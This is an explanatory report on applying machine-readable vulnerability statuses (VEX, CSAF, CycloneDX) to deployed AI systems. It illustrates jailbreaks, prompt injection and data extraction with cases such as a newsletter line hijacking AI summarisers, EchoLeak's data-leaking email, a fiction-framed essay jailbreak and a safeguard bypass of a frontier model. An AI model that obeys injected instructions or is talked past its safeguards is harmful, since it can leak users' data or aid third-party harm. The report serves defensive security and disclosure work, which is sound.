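# Machine-Readable Vulnerability Status for Deployed AI Models: Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Data Extraction

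## What is a vulnerability status, and why might AI systems need one?

A vulnerability status is a published value, such as "affected" or "not affected", that describes how a known weakness applies to a particular system. Suppliers of ordinary software can publish these values in a standard format called VEX, developed by a group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021) defines a VEX as "an assertion about the status of a vulnerability in specific products". Suppliers of AI systems have no equivalent for attacks that target a model's behaviour rather than its code, the best known of which are jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction. Whether a status could mean anything for these attacks is an open question.

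Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. The insurer bought access to the model from a large AI company, wrote its own instructions for it and connected it to the claims database. The head of security reads that a new attack works on "leading models" and wants to know whether it works on the assistant. If the news were about a flaw in the insurer's web server, she could look up the flaw's identifier, find the supplier's statement for her version and know within minutes whether to act. She has no standard place to look for the assistant, so she can write to the model's developer and wait, search blog posts, or try the attack herself if its discoverers have published enough of it.

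A headline saying that "leading models" can be jailbroken is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular model is vulnerable. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, measured under identical conditions how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

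One of the models that held, Claude Fable 5, had been put under US export controls only weeks before. The US government imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It maintained that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it also trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. For a business that had built a product on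 Fable 5, Anthropic's percentage was the closest available equivalent to a vulnerability status. It appeared in the prose of an announcement, which did not give an identifier for the technique, the number of attempts behind the figure, or any indication of whether it held for a product with its own instructions and tools.

### Whose system, and which system

The *developer* trains and supplies the model. The *deployer* builds it into a product or uses it in an organisation, as the insurer does. Customers interact with the *deployed system*, which consists of the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before anything a user types), filters, tools, data access and settings. *Safeguards* are the parts of this system meant to stop misuse, namely refusal training, input and output filters, access limits and monitoring.

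A vulnerability status should describe a deployed system, because the same model can be deployed with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable 5 and fewer on Mythos 5, so a single status for the model would be wrong for one of them. One product can also answer with either of two models. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

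Developers have the same problem when outsiders report flaws. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, version and access channel to fix a flaw, since the same model reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms have a structured field only for the model's name.

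A status is a single value. A *status record* is the machine-readable statement that contains it, along with the system, the named vulnerability and the grounds for the status. NTIA points out that a supplier could put the same information in an email, but a program can match machine-readable records against an organisation's list of components and keep the results up to date.

### Three kinds of attack

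In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a homework tutor that must not write whole essays might write one when a pupil presents it as a speech in a play. The attacker is the user, who works against the rules of the developer or the deployer. Any harm may fall on a third party, which is why developers worry more about jailbreaks that produce malware than about those that produce homework.

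In *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually an outsider and the target is the user or the operator. For example, somebody hides a line in a newsletter telling any AI assistant that summarises it to finish by praising a brand of biscuit, and a reader who asked for a plain summary gets an advertisement. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls this indirect delivery. In direct delivery, the attacker is the user, typing into the interface. EchoLeak was a more serious indirect case, in which an email carried instructions that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data it had permission to read.

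*Data extraction* means getting a model to output training data or other information that it holds and should not reveal. For example, a cooking assistant might reproduce word for word an unpublished family recipe from its training data. The attacker is whoever asks the questions, and the person harmed is the recipe's owner, who may never have used the assistant. What a model "should not reveal" depends on the supplier. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to disclose its system prompt, and publishes such prompts itself, but an insurer that had put its settlement limits in a system prompt would want to keep them secret.

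The categories overlap. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that leaked data, and OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Two suppliers could file the same event under different categories, so a status has to refer to something narrower than a category.

### Name, severity, status and score

People discussing AI security often conflate four kinds of information. The table gives an example of each, based on an invented attack on the insurer's assistant.

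| | What it describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An attack or weakness, wherever it works | "Attack 2026-017" |
| Severity | The harm the attack could do where it works | High |
| Status | One system's position towards one named attack | Claims assistant, release 4.2: affected |
| Benchmark score | One model's results over a whole set of attacks | Broke in 6% of attempts |

The well-established CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each disclosed software vulnerability a unique identifier and a description. A weakness or attack with a stable identifier like this is a *named vulnerability*. Only some AI attacks have one. EchoLeak, for example, is listed as CVE-2025-32711, but it involves a flaw in a particular product. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes assigning CVEs to models, arguing that adversarial prompts, poisoned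 training data and data leakage do not fit the programme's definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has a stake in the answer. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project, does assign identifiers to AI vulnerabilities. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public entries from 2022 and 2023, and notes that the database concentrates on the development phase and does not yet cover deployment.

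McHugh recommends naming attacks by what the attacker wants the system to do, because many different phrasings can lead a model to take the same action. A name tied to one exact wording would no longer apply once someone paraphrased the attack.

Severity has had far more attention than status. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a rating framework for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), assessors give a jailbreak from zero to three points on each of four counts: how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy the technique is to use, and how easy it is to find. An earlier draft from Anthropic uses similar criteria and includes an example in which severity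 changes but status does not. A jailbreak that lets a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated as severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The model behaves identically in both cases, and its status would be "affected" in both.

An agreed severity scale might have shortened the argument between Anthropic and the government in June, but a customer could not have used it to find out whether its own coding tool was still vulnerable to the Amazon technique.

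Many benchmark scores are now available. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Results vary much more on prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%.

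Those figures would help the insurer choose a model. They would not help its head of security on the morning of the headline, because a model may be vulnerable to a new attack or resist it, whatever its average score. She also couldn't find out whether the test included that attack, because Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

### What deployers and auditors would do with a status

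A deployer would use a status to decide what to do right away. If the claims assistant is affected, the insurer can cut its access to the database, require human approval for payments or take it offline until a fix arrives. If it is not affected, staff can move on to other work, which is most of VEX's appeal in ordinary software. The insurer might also ask for statuses before it buys a model, and again after each update.

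At present, news of a flaw may not reach every developer whose system it affects. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, even though some flaws affect many systems, so the person who finds such a flaw must report it separately to each developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave reports from experience at FAR.AI that developers listen but contest severity, set their own timelines for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. He runs an organisation that makes such reports professionally, so this is one side's account, though the Fable 5 affair is consistent with his point about severity.

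Deployers that host their own copy of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) are in a harder position because the developer no longer controls the safeguards around it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that such a deployer wants to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in" by default. A vulnerability status for one named attack would provide only a small part of that general assurance.

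Auditors, whether they work for the company, a certification body or a regulator, need a record more than they need speed. They want to see who asserted "not affected", when, for which configuration and after what testing, and whether the deployer did anything when the answer was "affected". MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak test that compares the share of acceptable answers a system gives in normal use with the share it gives under known attacks. MLCommons intends the difference, called the "Resilience Gap", to feed auditable records for governance frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor could do little with a "not affected" given without grounds, and a deployer who relied on it might be worse off than one who had no answer and stayed cautious.

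### Why the software model does not carry over easily

A model may resist one wording of an attack and fail against another, whereas a given release of a program either contains a flawed piece of code or does not.

A software product can contain flawed code and never run it, but an engineer can at least inspect the code to find out whether it does. Testing a model settles little, even when the same prompt is repeated exactly. Kumari notes in *Explained*, a news article on jailbreaks, that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it.

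A recent experiment shows that a large number of blocked attacks can be misleading. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool, PISmith, produced 7,132 working prompt injections, and the other, RL-Hammer, produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective new attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools reusing one successful trick in thousands of rewordings. The test was small, and the 40 tasks were known weak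 spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A supplier could truthfully announce that it had trained such a model against more than 7,000 working attacks, and a customer could easily conclude that the vulnerability had been fixed.

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, no supplier could honestly publish the status "not affected by jailbreaks", and could at most make a narrower statement about a named attack and a stated test.

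### How far things have got

As of December 2026, no standards body, government or industry group appears to have adopted a standard for publishing a model's status with respect to a named jailbreak, prompt injection or data extraction attack. Most of the existing proposals and partial standards cover something related to status instead. The Frontier Model Forum's framework is for severity. The Forum is taking comments on it until December 21 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it in the meantime. FLARE-AI, built by Longpre and colleagues, turns a finding into a machine-readable report and can send it to several developers and registries at once, but the report records what the finder observed, not the status of each recipient's product.

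Two other proposals borrow directly from VEX. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a machine-readable inventory of an AI system with statuses such as "Not Affected" and "Under Investigation". Those statuses apply to CVEs in the software components around the model, so they would not cover a jailbreak. AIVEX, by the independent researcher Devashri Datta, would add AI-specific fields to an existing VEX format, including the model's origin and the physical danger if an attack succeeds. Datta told SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* that the working group in charge of that format is actively considering the proposal. She also said the industry does not yet have a standard for what exploitation means when the vulnerable component is a model acting in the world.

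## How does machine-readable status work for ordinary software?

Most commercial software contains components that its supplier did not write. A supplier can list them in a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the product's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a customer who has the SBOM can see that the product contains it, but not whether the flaw does any harm there. The flaw is often harmless because the product blocks the attack elsewhere or never runs the flawed part. The supplier can use VEX to tell customers which flaws they can ignore.

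The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took over from NTIA as host of the working group behind VEX. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) lists what a VEX document must contain, whatever its file format. The list has limited authority because it did not go through a formal standards process and CISA does not present it as official policy.

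### What a VEX contains

A VEX document is a container for one or more *statements*. Each statement gives one status for one vulnerability and applies it to one or more products. CISA requires these fields:

- for the document: an identifier, a version number, the author, and the times of first issue and last update;
- for each statement: a version number and the same two times, the vulnerability's identifier and description, at least one product identifier, and the status.

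The author must be a person or an organisation, but does not have to be the supplier. CISA recommends a well-known identifier for the vulnerability, such as a CVE, but lets authors make up their own. A product identifier can refer to one version, a range of versions or everything a supplier sells.

VEX has no default status. If a product does not appear in a document, the customer cannot conclude that it is unaffected.

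| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The vulnerability does not affect the product, and nobody needs to act | A coded justification or, failing that, a written impact statement |
| Affected | The vulnerability affects the product, and the author recommends action | An action statement, which should describe how to remove or reduce the problem |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing |
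| Under investigation | The author or someone else is still looking into it | Nothing, but the status should change when the investigation ends |

A component and the product that contains it can have different statuses. Suppliers often use VEX to record that a product is not affected by a vulnerability in one of its libraries.

### Five reasons for "not affected"

The working group that NTIA convened defined five justifications in June 2022. Each one asserts a different fact about the product.

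| Justification | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The product does not contain the flawed component | A program without any Java code cannot have the flaw in Log4j, a Java library |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The component is there, but the flawed code is not | The compiler stripped out the flawed function |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The flawed code is there, but the product never runs it | A program used the encryption library OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never ran the code behind the Heartbleed flaw |
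| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The product may run the code, but an attacker cannot use it to trigger the flaw | A flawed logging function runs only when hardware fails |
| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection stops the attack | The product cleans the user's input before it reaches the flawed function |

The last two are easy to confuse, and the working group separates them using EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing. If a device's network ports for file sharing are switched off and its user cannot switch them on, an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code. If the ports are on but protected by the device's own firewall, the device has an inline mitigation. An expert has to analyse the structure of the code before a supplier can claim either.

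An inline mitigation must "completely prevent exploitation based on known attack vectors". Attackers must not be able to bypass it, and the user must not be able to configure it or turn it off. A firewall that the customer's own staff manage would not qualify.

All five justifications are assertions, which the reader may accept or reject. They also apply to one known vulnerability at a time. The working group left out attacks that chain a known flaw with an undiscovered one.

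### From a flaw to a silenced alert

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example also runs ClaimStore 3.2, an archive for customers' documents, which contains libquill, a library for reading and writing images. (Both are invented.) A researcher discovers that an attacker can use a specially made TIFF image to take over any program that opens it with libquill. The CVE programme assigns the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-99999, and the public entry lists libquill versions 2.4.0 to 2.4.6 as affected.

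That night the insurer's scanner compares ClaimStore's SBOM with the public vulnerability databases. The SBOM lists libquill 2.4.3, so the scanner raises a critical alert. It matched only a name and a version number, and has no information about how ClaimStore uses the library.

ClaimStore's supplier publishes the status "under investigation" and gives the problem to an engineer. Apache's *How I learned to Stop Worrying and Love the VEX*, an account from the Log4j project, breaks this kind of work into three steps. The engineer has to identify the exact function behind the CVE, which the public description rarely names. She then traces whether the product can reach that function, and checks whether anything along the way validates the input. In this case she can stop early, because ClaimStore uses libquill only to draw barcodes on cover sheets and never calls the TIFF reader. The supplier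 replaces the earlier statement with this one, in the OpenVEX format:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-99999" },
  "products": [ { "@id": "pkg:generic/claimstore@3.2" } ],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "impact_statement": "ClaimStore only writes barcodes with libquill and never calls the TIFF reader."
}
```

The insurer's vulnerability tracker imports the statement and closes the alert. DefectDojo, one such tracker, deactivates a finding when the status is "not affected" or "fixed" and leaves it active when the status is "affected". When the status is "under investigation", it leaves the finding active but lowers the severity to "Info" and marks the finding as unverified. It also keeps findings with unrecognised statuses active, so that a status added to the format in future cannot hide a real vulnerability.

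Six months later the supplier releases ClaimStore 3.3, which lets customers upload TIFF scans. The old statement covers only version 3.2, so the new release has no status until the supplier issues one. If version 3.3 still contains the old libquill, its status will probably have to be "affected".

Real statements look much the same. FINOS, a financial software foundation, documents one for its project 5-Spot, which contains the library libxml2. The statement uses the same justification as ClaimStore's and explains that 5-Spot never parses untrusted XML. The project's build system rejects code changes that include a malformed VEX file.

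### The same status in three formats

Suppliers can write a VEX in several formats, of which OpenVEX, CSAF and CycloneDX are the main ones.

OpenVEX does nothing except VEX. It uses the working group's names for the statuses and justifications, and its specification is still a draft.

CSAF, the Common Security Advisory Framework, comes from the standards body OASIS and covers entire security advisories, with VEX as one of its profiles. It is the most formally established of the three. OASIS (2025) announced that version 2.0 had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, and OASIS (2026) has since released a second draft of version 2.1 for public comment. A CSAF author records a product's status by putting the product on a list, rather than attaching a status to it. ClaimStore 3.2 would go on the `known_not_affected` list, with the justification in a separate field called `flags`.

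CycloneDX is primarily a format for SBOMs, so a single file can hold both the inventory and the statuses. The `state` field holds the status, and crystaldoc.info's *CycloneDX::VulnerabilityAnalysis*, which documents a software library for the format, lists six possible values for it.

| VEX status | OpenVEX | CSAF | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | `not_affected` | `known_not_affected` | `not_affected`, `false_positive` |
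| Affected | `affected` | `known_affected`, `first_affected`, `last_affected` | `exploitable` |
| Fixed | `fixed` | `fixed`, `first_fixed` | `resolved`, `resolved_with_pedigree` |
| Under investigation | `under_investigation` | `under_investigation` | `in_triage` |

The rows match only roughly. CSAF can record which version first had the flaw and which first had the fix, but that detail is lost in translation to OpenVEX. CycloneDX has a separate value for a false positive, where the scanner wrongly linked the vulnerability to the component. In the other two formats, the supplier would probably have to call this "not affected".

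CSAF can also identify the product more precisely. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025) gives the example of a Cisco network program that might be vulnerable only when installed on Windows. The advisory's writer can define "the program installed on Windows" as a separate product with its own status. According to DevGuard's *CSAF & VEX Standards*, a library that a product reaches by two different routes can also have a different status for each route.

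The justifications are harder to translate. CSAF and OpenVEX use the working group's five codes, while CycloneDX's *Enumeration AnalysisJustification* contains nine. One of the nine, `code_not_reachable`, corresponds closely to `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path`, so ClaimStore's statement would keep its meaning in translation. The statement about the device with its file-sharing ports switched off would be harder to translate. Its supplier would probably choose `requires_configuration`, which, according to MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Enum::ImpactAnalysisJustification*, means that an exploit "requires a configurable option to be set/unset". The working group has no such code and instead covers this case with its code about what an attacker can control.

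A translation can also make a claim stronger than its author intended. CycloneDX has four codes for protection, including `protected_at_perimeter` and `protected_by_mitigating_control`. The nearest VEX code is `inline_mitigations_already_exist`, which means that the protection is part of the product and the user cannot disable it. A supplier who meant a customer's firewall would not have claimed that. OpenVEX's maintainers call the need to translate CycloneDX labels "not ideal".

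Companies have to make similar choices when they convert their own labels. Black Duck's *CycloneDX Data Fields* shows that the company's commercial scanner converts both "new" and "needs review" to `in_triage`, so a customer who receives that value cannot tell whether anybody has started to investigate.

### How well it works in practice

Microsoft began publishing VEX files in October 2025, starting with one product, Azure Linux. The files cover CVEs that other organisations assigned to vulnerabilities in third-party components. Microsoft already published machine-readable advisories for the CVEs it assigns itself. In *Toward greater transparency*, Microsoft promises customers fewer false alarms and describes a gradual "crawl, walk, run" extension to other products, but it gives no measurements of the benefit so far.

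Even an experienced publisher can produce a confusing file. A user of Red Hat's VEX files reported that one of them listed two versions of a directory server as not affected because the vulnerable code was absent, yet also listed a workaround for them. The user was not sure whether this was a mistake or deliberate.

The main cost of VEX files is engineers' time. Apache estimates that some companies spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year on them. Log4j's volunteer maintainers at first decided not to publish any because they would have had to assess about 100 dependencies. They reconsidered after helping the Kafka project adopt a newer version of Log4j. Kafka's developers worried that an optional component for reading configuration files would bring in new vulnerabilities. The Log4j team knew that typical flaws in the component were not exploitable because it reads only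 trusted files, but they had not recorded this where a scanner could find it.

Automation may reduce the work involved. The company OpenRefactory has built a tool that finds the vulnerable function and traces the paths to it, and a person then reviews the result. One of its first uses was on the search engine Apache Solr, which turned out not to be vulnerable to a newly published flaw in a library it uses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives suppliers another reason to do this work, because it forbids them to sell digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Apache's account suggests that a company could use Solr's VEX file to show a regulator that a vulnerability is not exploitable in its product.

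However, automated tools disagree with one another. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools that generate VEX reports on the same 48 software containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. They chose 32 containers at random, eight because the public registry Docker Hub listed no vulnerabilities in them, and eight because it listed the most. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities.

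For each pair of tools, the researchers divided the number of findings that both reported by the number that either reported:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. The most similar pair, Trivy and Grype, scored 0.69. Snyk and Vexy scored 0, and no vulnerability appeared in all seven tools' reports. The best-matching group of five tools agreed on 3.4% of their combined findings.

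The tools disagree partly because databases often use different identifiers for the same flaw. One flaw in the Python library Jinja has a CVE number, a GitHub number and a third number from the company Snyk. Churakova and colleagues counted a match only when two tools gave the same identifier for both the vulnerability and the component. Naming cannot be the whole explanation, because the score for Trivy and Grype rose only to 0.76 when the researchers looked at CVE numbers alone. Giving the tools the same SBOM did not make them agree either. The best predictor of similar reports was the number of databases two tools had in common (a correlation of 0.88).

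The researchers had no correct list to compare the reports with, so they could not tell which tools were wrong. They also tested whether the tools find the same vulnerabilities, not whether they agree that a product is "not affected". Two of the seven tools had no status field. The results therefore bear more on the scanner's alert in the ClaimStore example than on the engineer's judgement. They still matter to the insurer, because a "not affected" statement for a CVE may fail to silence an alert that the insurer's scanner has listed under another identifier.

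Customers can also rarely check the engineer's judgement. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, interviewed 17 people who worked with SBOMs and surveyed another 65. One interviewee, a developer and security researcher in the United States, said of VEX that it is "very, very hard to prove a negative". The interviewee argued that a customer who doubts a "not affected" status can disprove it only by building a working exploit, which might make things worse. This was one person's opinion, and the survey did not ask the other participants about it. A second interviewee, who used to work on the attacking side, warned that patient hackers combine several flaws that look harmless on their own, a kind of attack that the working group left out of VEX.

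Some of the justifications are easier to check than "very hard" suggests. Anyone who can open the package can confirm that a component is missing. The programming language Go has a checker, govulncheck, that automatically reports "not affected" if it finds that a program does not call the vulnerable code, and anyone with the source code can rerun it. The insurer does not have ClaimStore's source code, so it has to trust the supplier. An inline mitigation is harder to check even with the source code, because the reviewer has to consider every known way of attacking it.

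### What VEX takes for granted

VEX depends on each vulnerability being a discrete flaw. The engineer could answer the question about ClaimStore because the vulnerability was in one function, which she could find and trace through the program. A supplier fixes such a flaw by changing a particular piece of code, and "fixed" means the product contains that change.

It also depends on an identifiable version. The copy of ClaimStore 3.2 on the insurer's server is the same as the one the engineer examined, and stays the same until somebody installs an update. If the supplier later revises its assessment of that version, customers need to find out. The CSAF draft from OASIS (2026) therefore requires a new major version of the document whenever a supplier removes a product from the "not affected" list, so that customers know to compare the document with their inventory again.

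The remaining assumption is that a supplier can give a checkable reason why a problem is absent. Most of the five justifications rest on a fact about the code, for example that it is missing or that the product never runs it. `inline_mitigations_already_exist` depends instead on how well a protection works against known attacks. It is the closest of the five to what an AI supplier could claim about a filter that blocks a jailbreak.

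## What exactly would receive a status?

The statement about ClaimStore was useful because it linked an identifier for the flaw in libquill to one for version 3.2 of the product. A status record for the insurer's claims assistant would need the same two kinds of identifier. Both are harder to supply for an AI system, because people disagree about what counts as a single jailbreak and because a model's name rarely refers to one unchanging thing.

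### How broadly to name an attack

In the earlier example, a homework tutor writes a whole essay when a pupil presents it as a speech in a play. Someone reporting this could name the pupil's exact message, the technique of presenting forbidden work as fiction, or jailbreaking in general, and the status would mean something different in each case.

| What the identifier names | Meaning of "affected" | Meaning of "not affected" |
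|---|---|---|
| One exact prompt | The tutor wrote the essay in reply to this message | The tutor refused this message every time a tester sent it |
| A technique | At least one message of this kind works | No message of this kind works, or at least none that the testers tried |
| A weakness class | At least one jailbreak works | No jailbreak works |

An exact prompt is the easiest thing to test, but its status would be the least useful to know. The tutor's supplier could earn "not affected" by blocking one sentence, and a pupil who changed a few words would still get the essay. This approach would also require too many identifiers, since each of the thousands of working prompt injections in the Waterloo experiment would need its own entry, even if it only reworded another.

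A status assigned to a whole weakness class would hardly vary between models. If Anthropic is right that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, every model is "affected by jailbreaks", and a buyer learns nothing from that status.

That leaves techniques, which are closest to what the insurer's head of security has in mind when she reads about a new attack. But techniques have no natural boundary. If a pupil asks for the essay as a letter in a novel, one tester might count it as the same technique and another as a new one, and they could then publish opposite statuses for the same tutor. The engineer who investigated ClaimStore did not have this problem, because she could see from the flawed function where the vulnerability began and ended. Someone would have to write down each technique's boundary, probably with examples.

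McHugh suggests naming attacks by the attacker's aim instead. Every trick that gets an essay out of the tutor would then share one identifier, so a reworded trick would still be covered. However, a supplier that blocked the play trick could not change the status to "fixed" while any other trick still worked.

The same choice arises for data extraction. A name could refer to the cooking assistant's one leaked recipe, to a method of getting models to recite training data, or to memorisation in general.

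### The existing catalogues

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of software weakness types, and suppliers use its numbers to classify individual flaws. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in June 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.

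CWE-1427's definition puts the fault in how the product constructs its prompts. But according to the longer description, which CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces, language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" the malicious ones. By that description, almost any assistant that reads outside text has the weakness to some degree, so CWE-1427 is a poor subject for a status, although it is a good label for sorting flaws.

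AVID, the open-source AI vulnerability database, distinguishes a *vulnerability* from a *report*, which records a concrete case. Several reports can belong to one vulnerability. A standard for statuses could use the same division, giving each attack a stable name and separately recording observations of it on particular systems. AVID has grown little. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counts 40 vulnerabilities, none later than 2023, and only ten reports. The latest two reports date from 2025, which the paper takes as a sign that the project is still active.

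One of the 2025 reports is about a small model that rates the mood of a text. The model scored the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The report belongs in AVID, which covers ethics and performance as well as security, but an insurer checking for attacks would have to filter it out. The report identifies the model by its name on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download.

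The LVE project, an open-source catalogue that began in 2023, records vulnerabilities closer to the level of the exact prompt. An entry typically contains a prompt template, a test for judging the output and the model on which the contributor demonstrated the problem. Anyone with access to that model can repeat the test, but the entry doesn't establish whether the problem also occurs on other models or with other wordings.

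### Should a model get a CVE?

CVE is the obvious source of names because security staff and their software already use it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) state that an identifier lets different parties share information "with confidence that they are referencing the appropriate Vulnerability". CNAs are organisations, such as software companies and national security agencies, that the programme authorises to assign identifiers.

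The CVE programme's position has developed slowly. At a workshop held by its board in spring 2024, participants applied the draft assignment rules to examples of AI flaws. According to notes from the CVE Board (2024), they concluded that there was "no reason" not to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities in large language models. In July, the programme published a blog post about AI, intended as the first in a series on what is in and out of scope.

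By August a working group was trying to decide what counts as a vulnerability in an AI product. Notes from that month's CVE Board (2024) meeting list some of its open questions, such as whether poor output is a vulnerability, and whether a product trained on medical conditions has one if an organisation uses it for business decisions and gets bad results. In December the CVE Board (2024) still had "guardrails" for AI assignments on its agenda.

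By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook meant to clarify when prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads a model from a file should get a CVE. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems come from the products built on a model, not from the model itself. This narrows the conclusion of the 2024 workshop but doesn't reverse it, since it still allows for some flaws in models.

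NVIDIA goes further and gives the fullest argument against CVEs for models. It sorts the proposed cases into three groups. Some are ordinary flaws in the software around the model, which NVIDIA says should get a CVE under that software's name. Others are supply-chain problems, such as tampered model files, for which it prefers supply-chain security measures. The rest are statistical properties of models, including memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial prompts, which NVIDIA argues do not meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability.

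It proposes two questions for deciding a case:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers "no" to both questions in almost every case. It argues that a jailbroken model is still computing outputs from its parameters as designed, and that any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training to make it misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The poisoned file is a distinct object that users can identify and replace, so a CVE might help them.

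The second question matters more for a status, and the answer depends on how broadly the identifier names the attack. An entry reading "this model is susceptible to jailbreaks" would add nothing. But models differ in how they respond to particular attacks. FAR.AI's tests broke some leading models and not others, and Anthropic's new filter changed how Fable 5 responded to one reported technique. Users of those models could have acted on an identifier for the specific technique. NVIDIA's objection is therefore much weaker against identifiers for techniques than against identifiers for whole classes of attack.

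NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through, for instance, a search box. The flaw is in the application that passed the text along, not in the database. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can reliably stop a database from treating a customer's text as a command, whereas a language model often cannot tell the two apart, according to the description of CWE-1427. The insurer's programmers could limit what the assistant can do, but they could not retrain the model. If the fix requires changing the model's refusal training, a CVE for the insurer's application would alert people who cannot make that change.

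The case for using CVE more broadly is based on consequences. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability, whether it exploits a database or a language model. This reasoning covers prompt injection and much data extraction, but it fits jailbreaks less well. NVIDIA reads CVE's policy as requiring harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a pupil who talks the tutor into writing an essay has not stolen data, altered a record or taken the service offline.

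*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) presents a thought experiment in which trained models receive their own CVEs. It gives some grounds for this. Like a library, a trained model is a component of a software system, has a defined version and can remain in use for a long time. The paper also cites a partial precedent, CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models", although the CVE was for Apple's software. The paper treats the trained model as one extreme among the things that could carry a CVE, and leaves open whether the training data or the software used to build the model would be a better choice.

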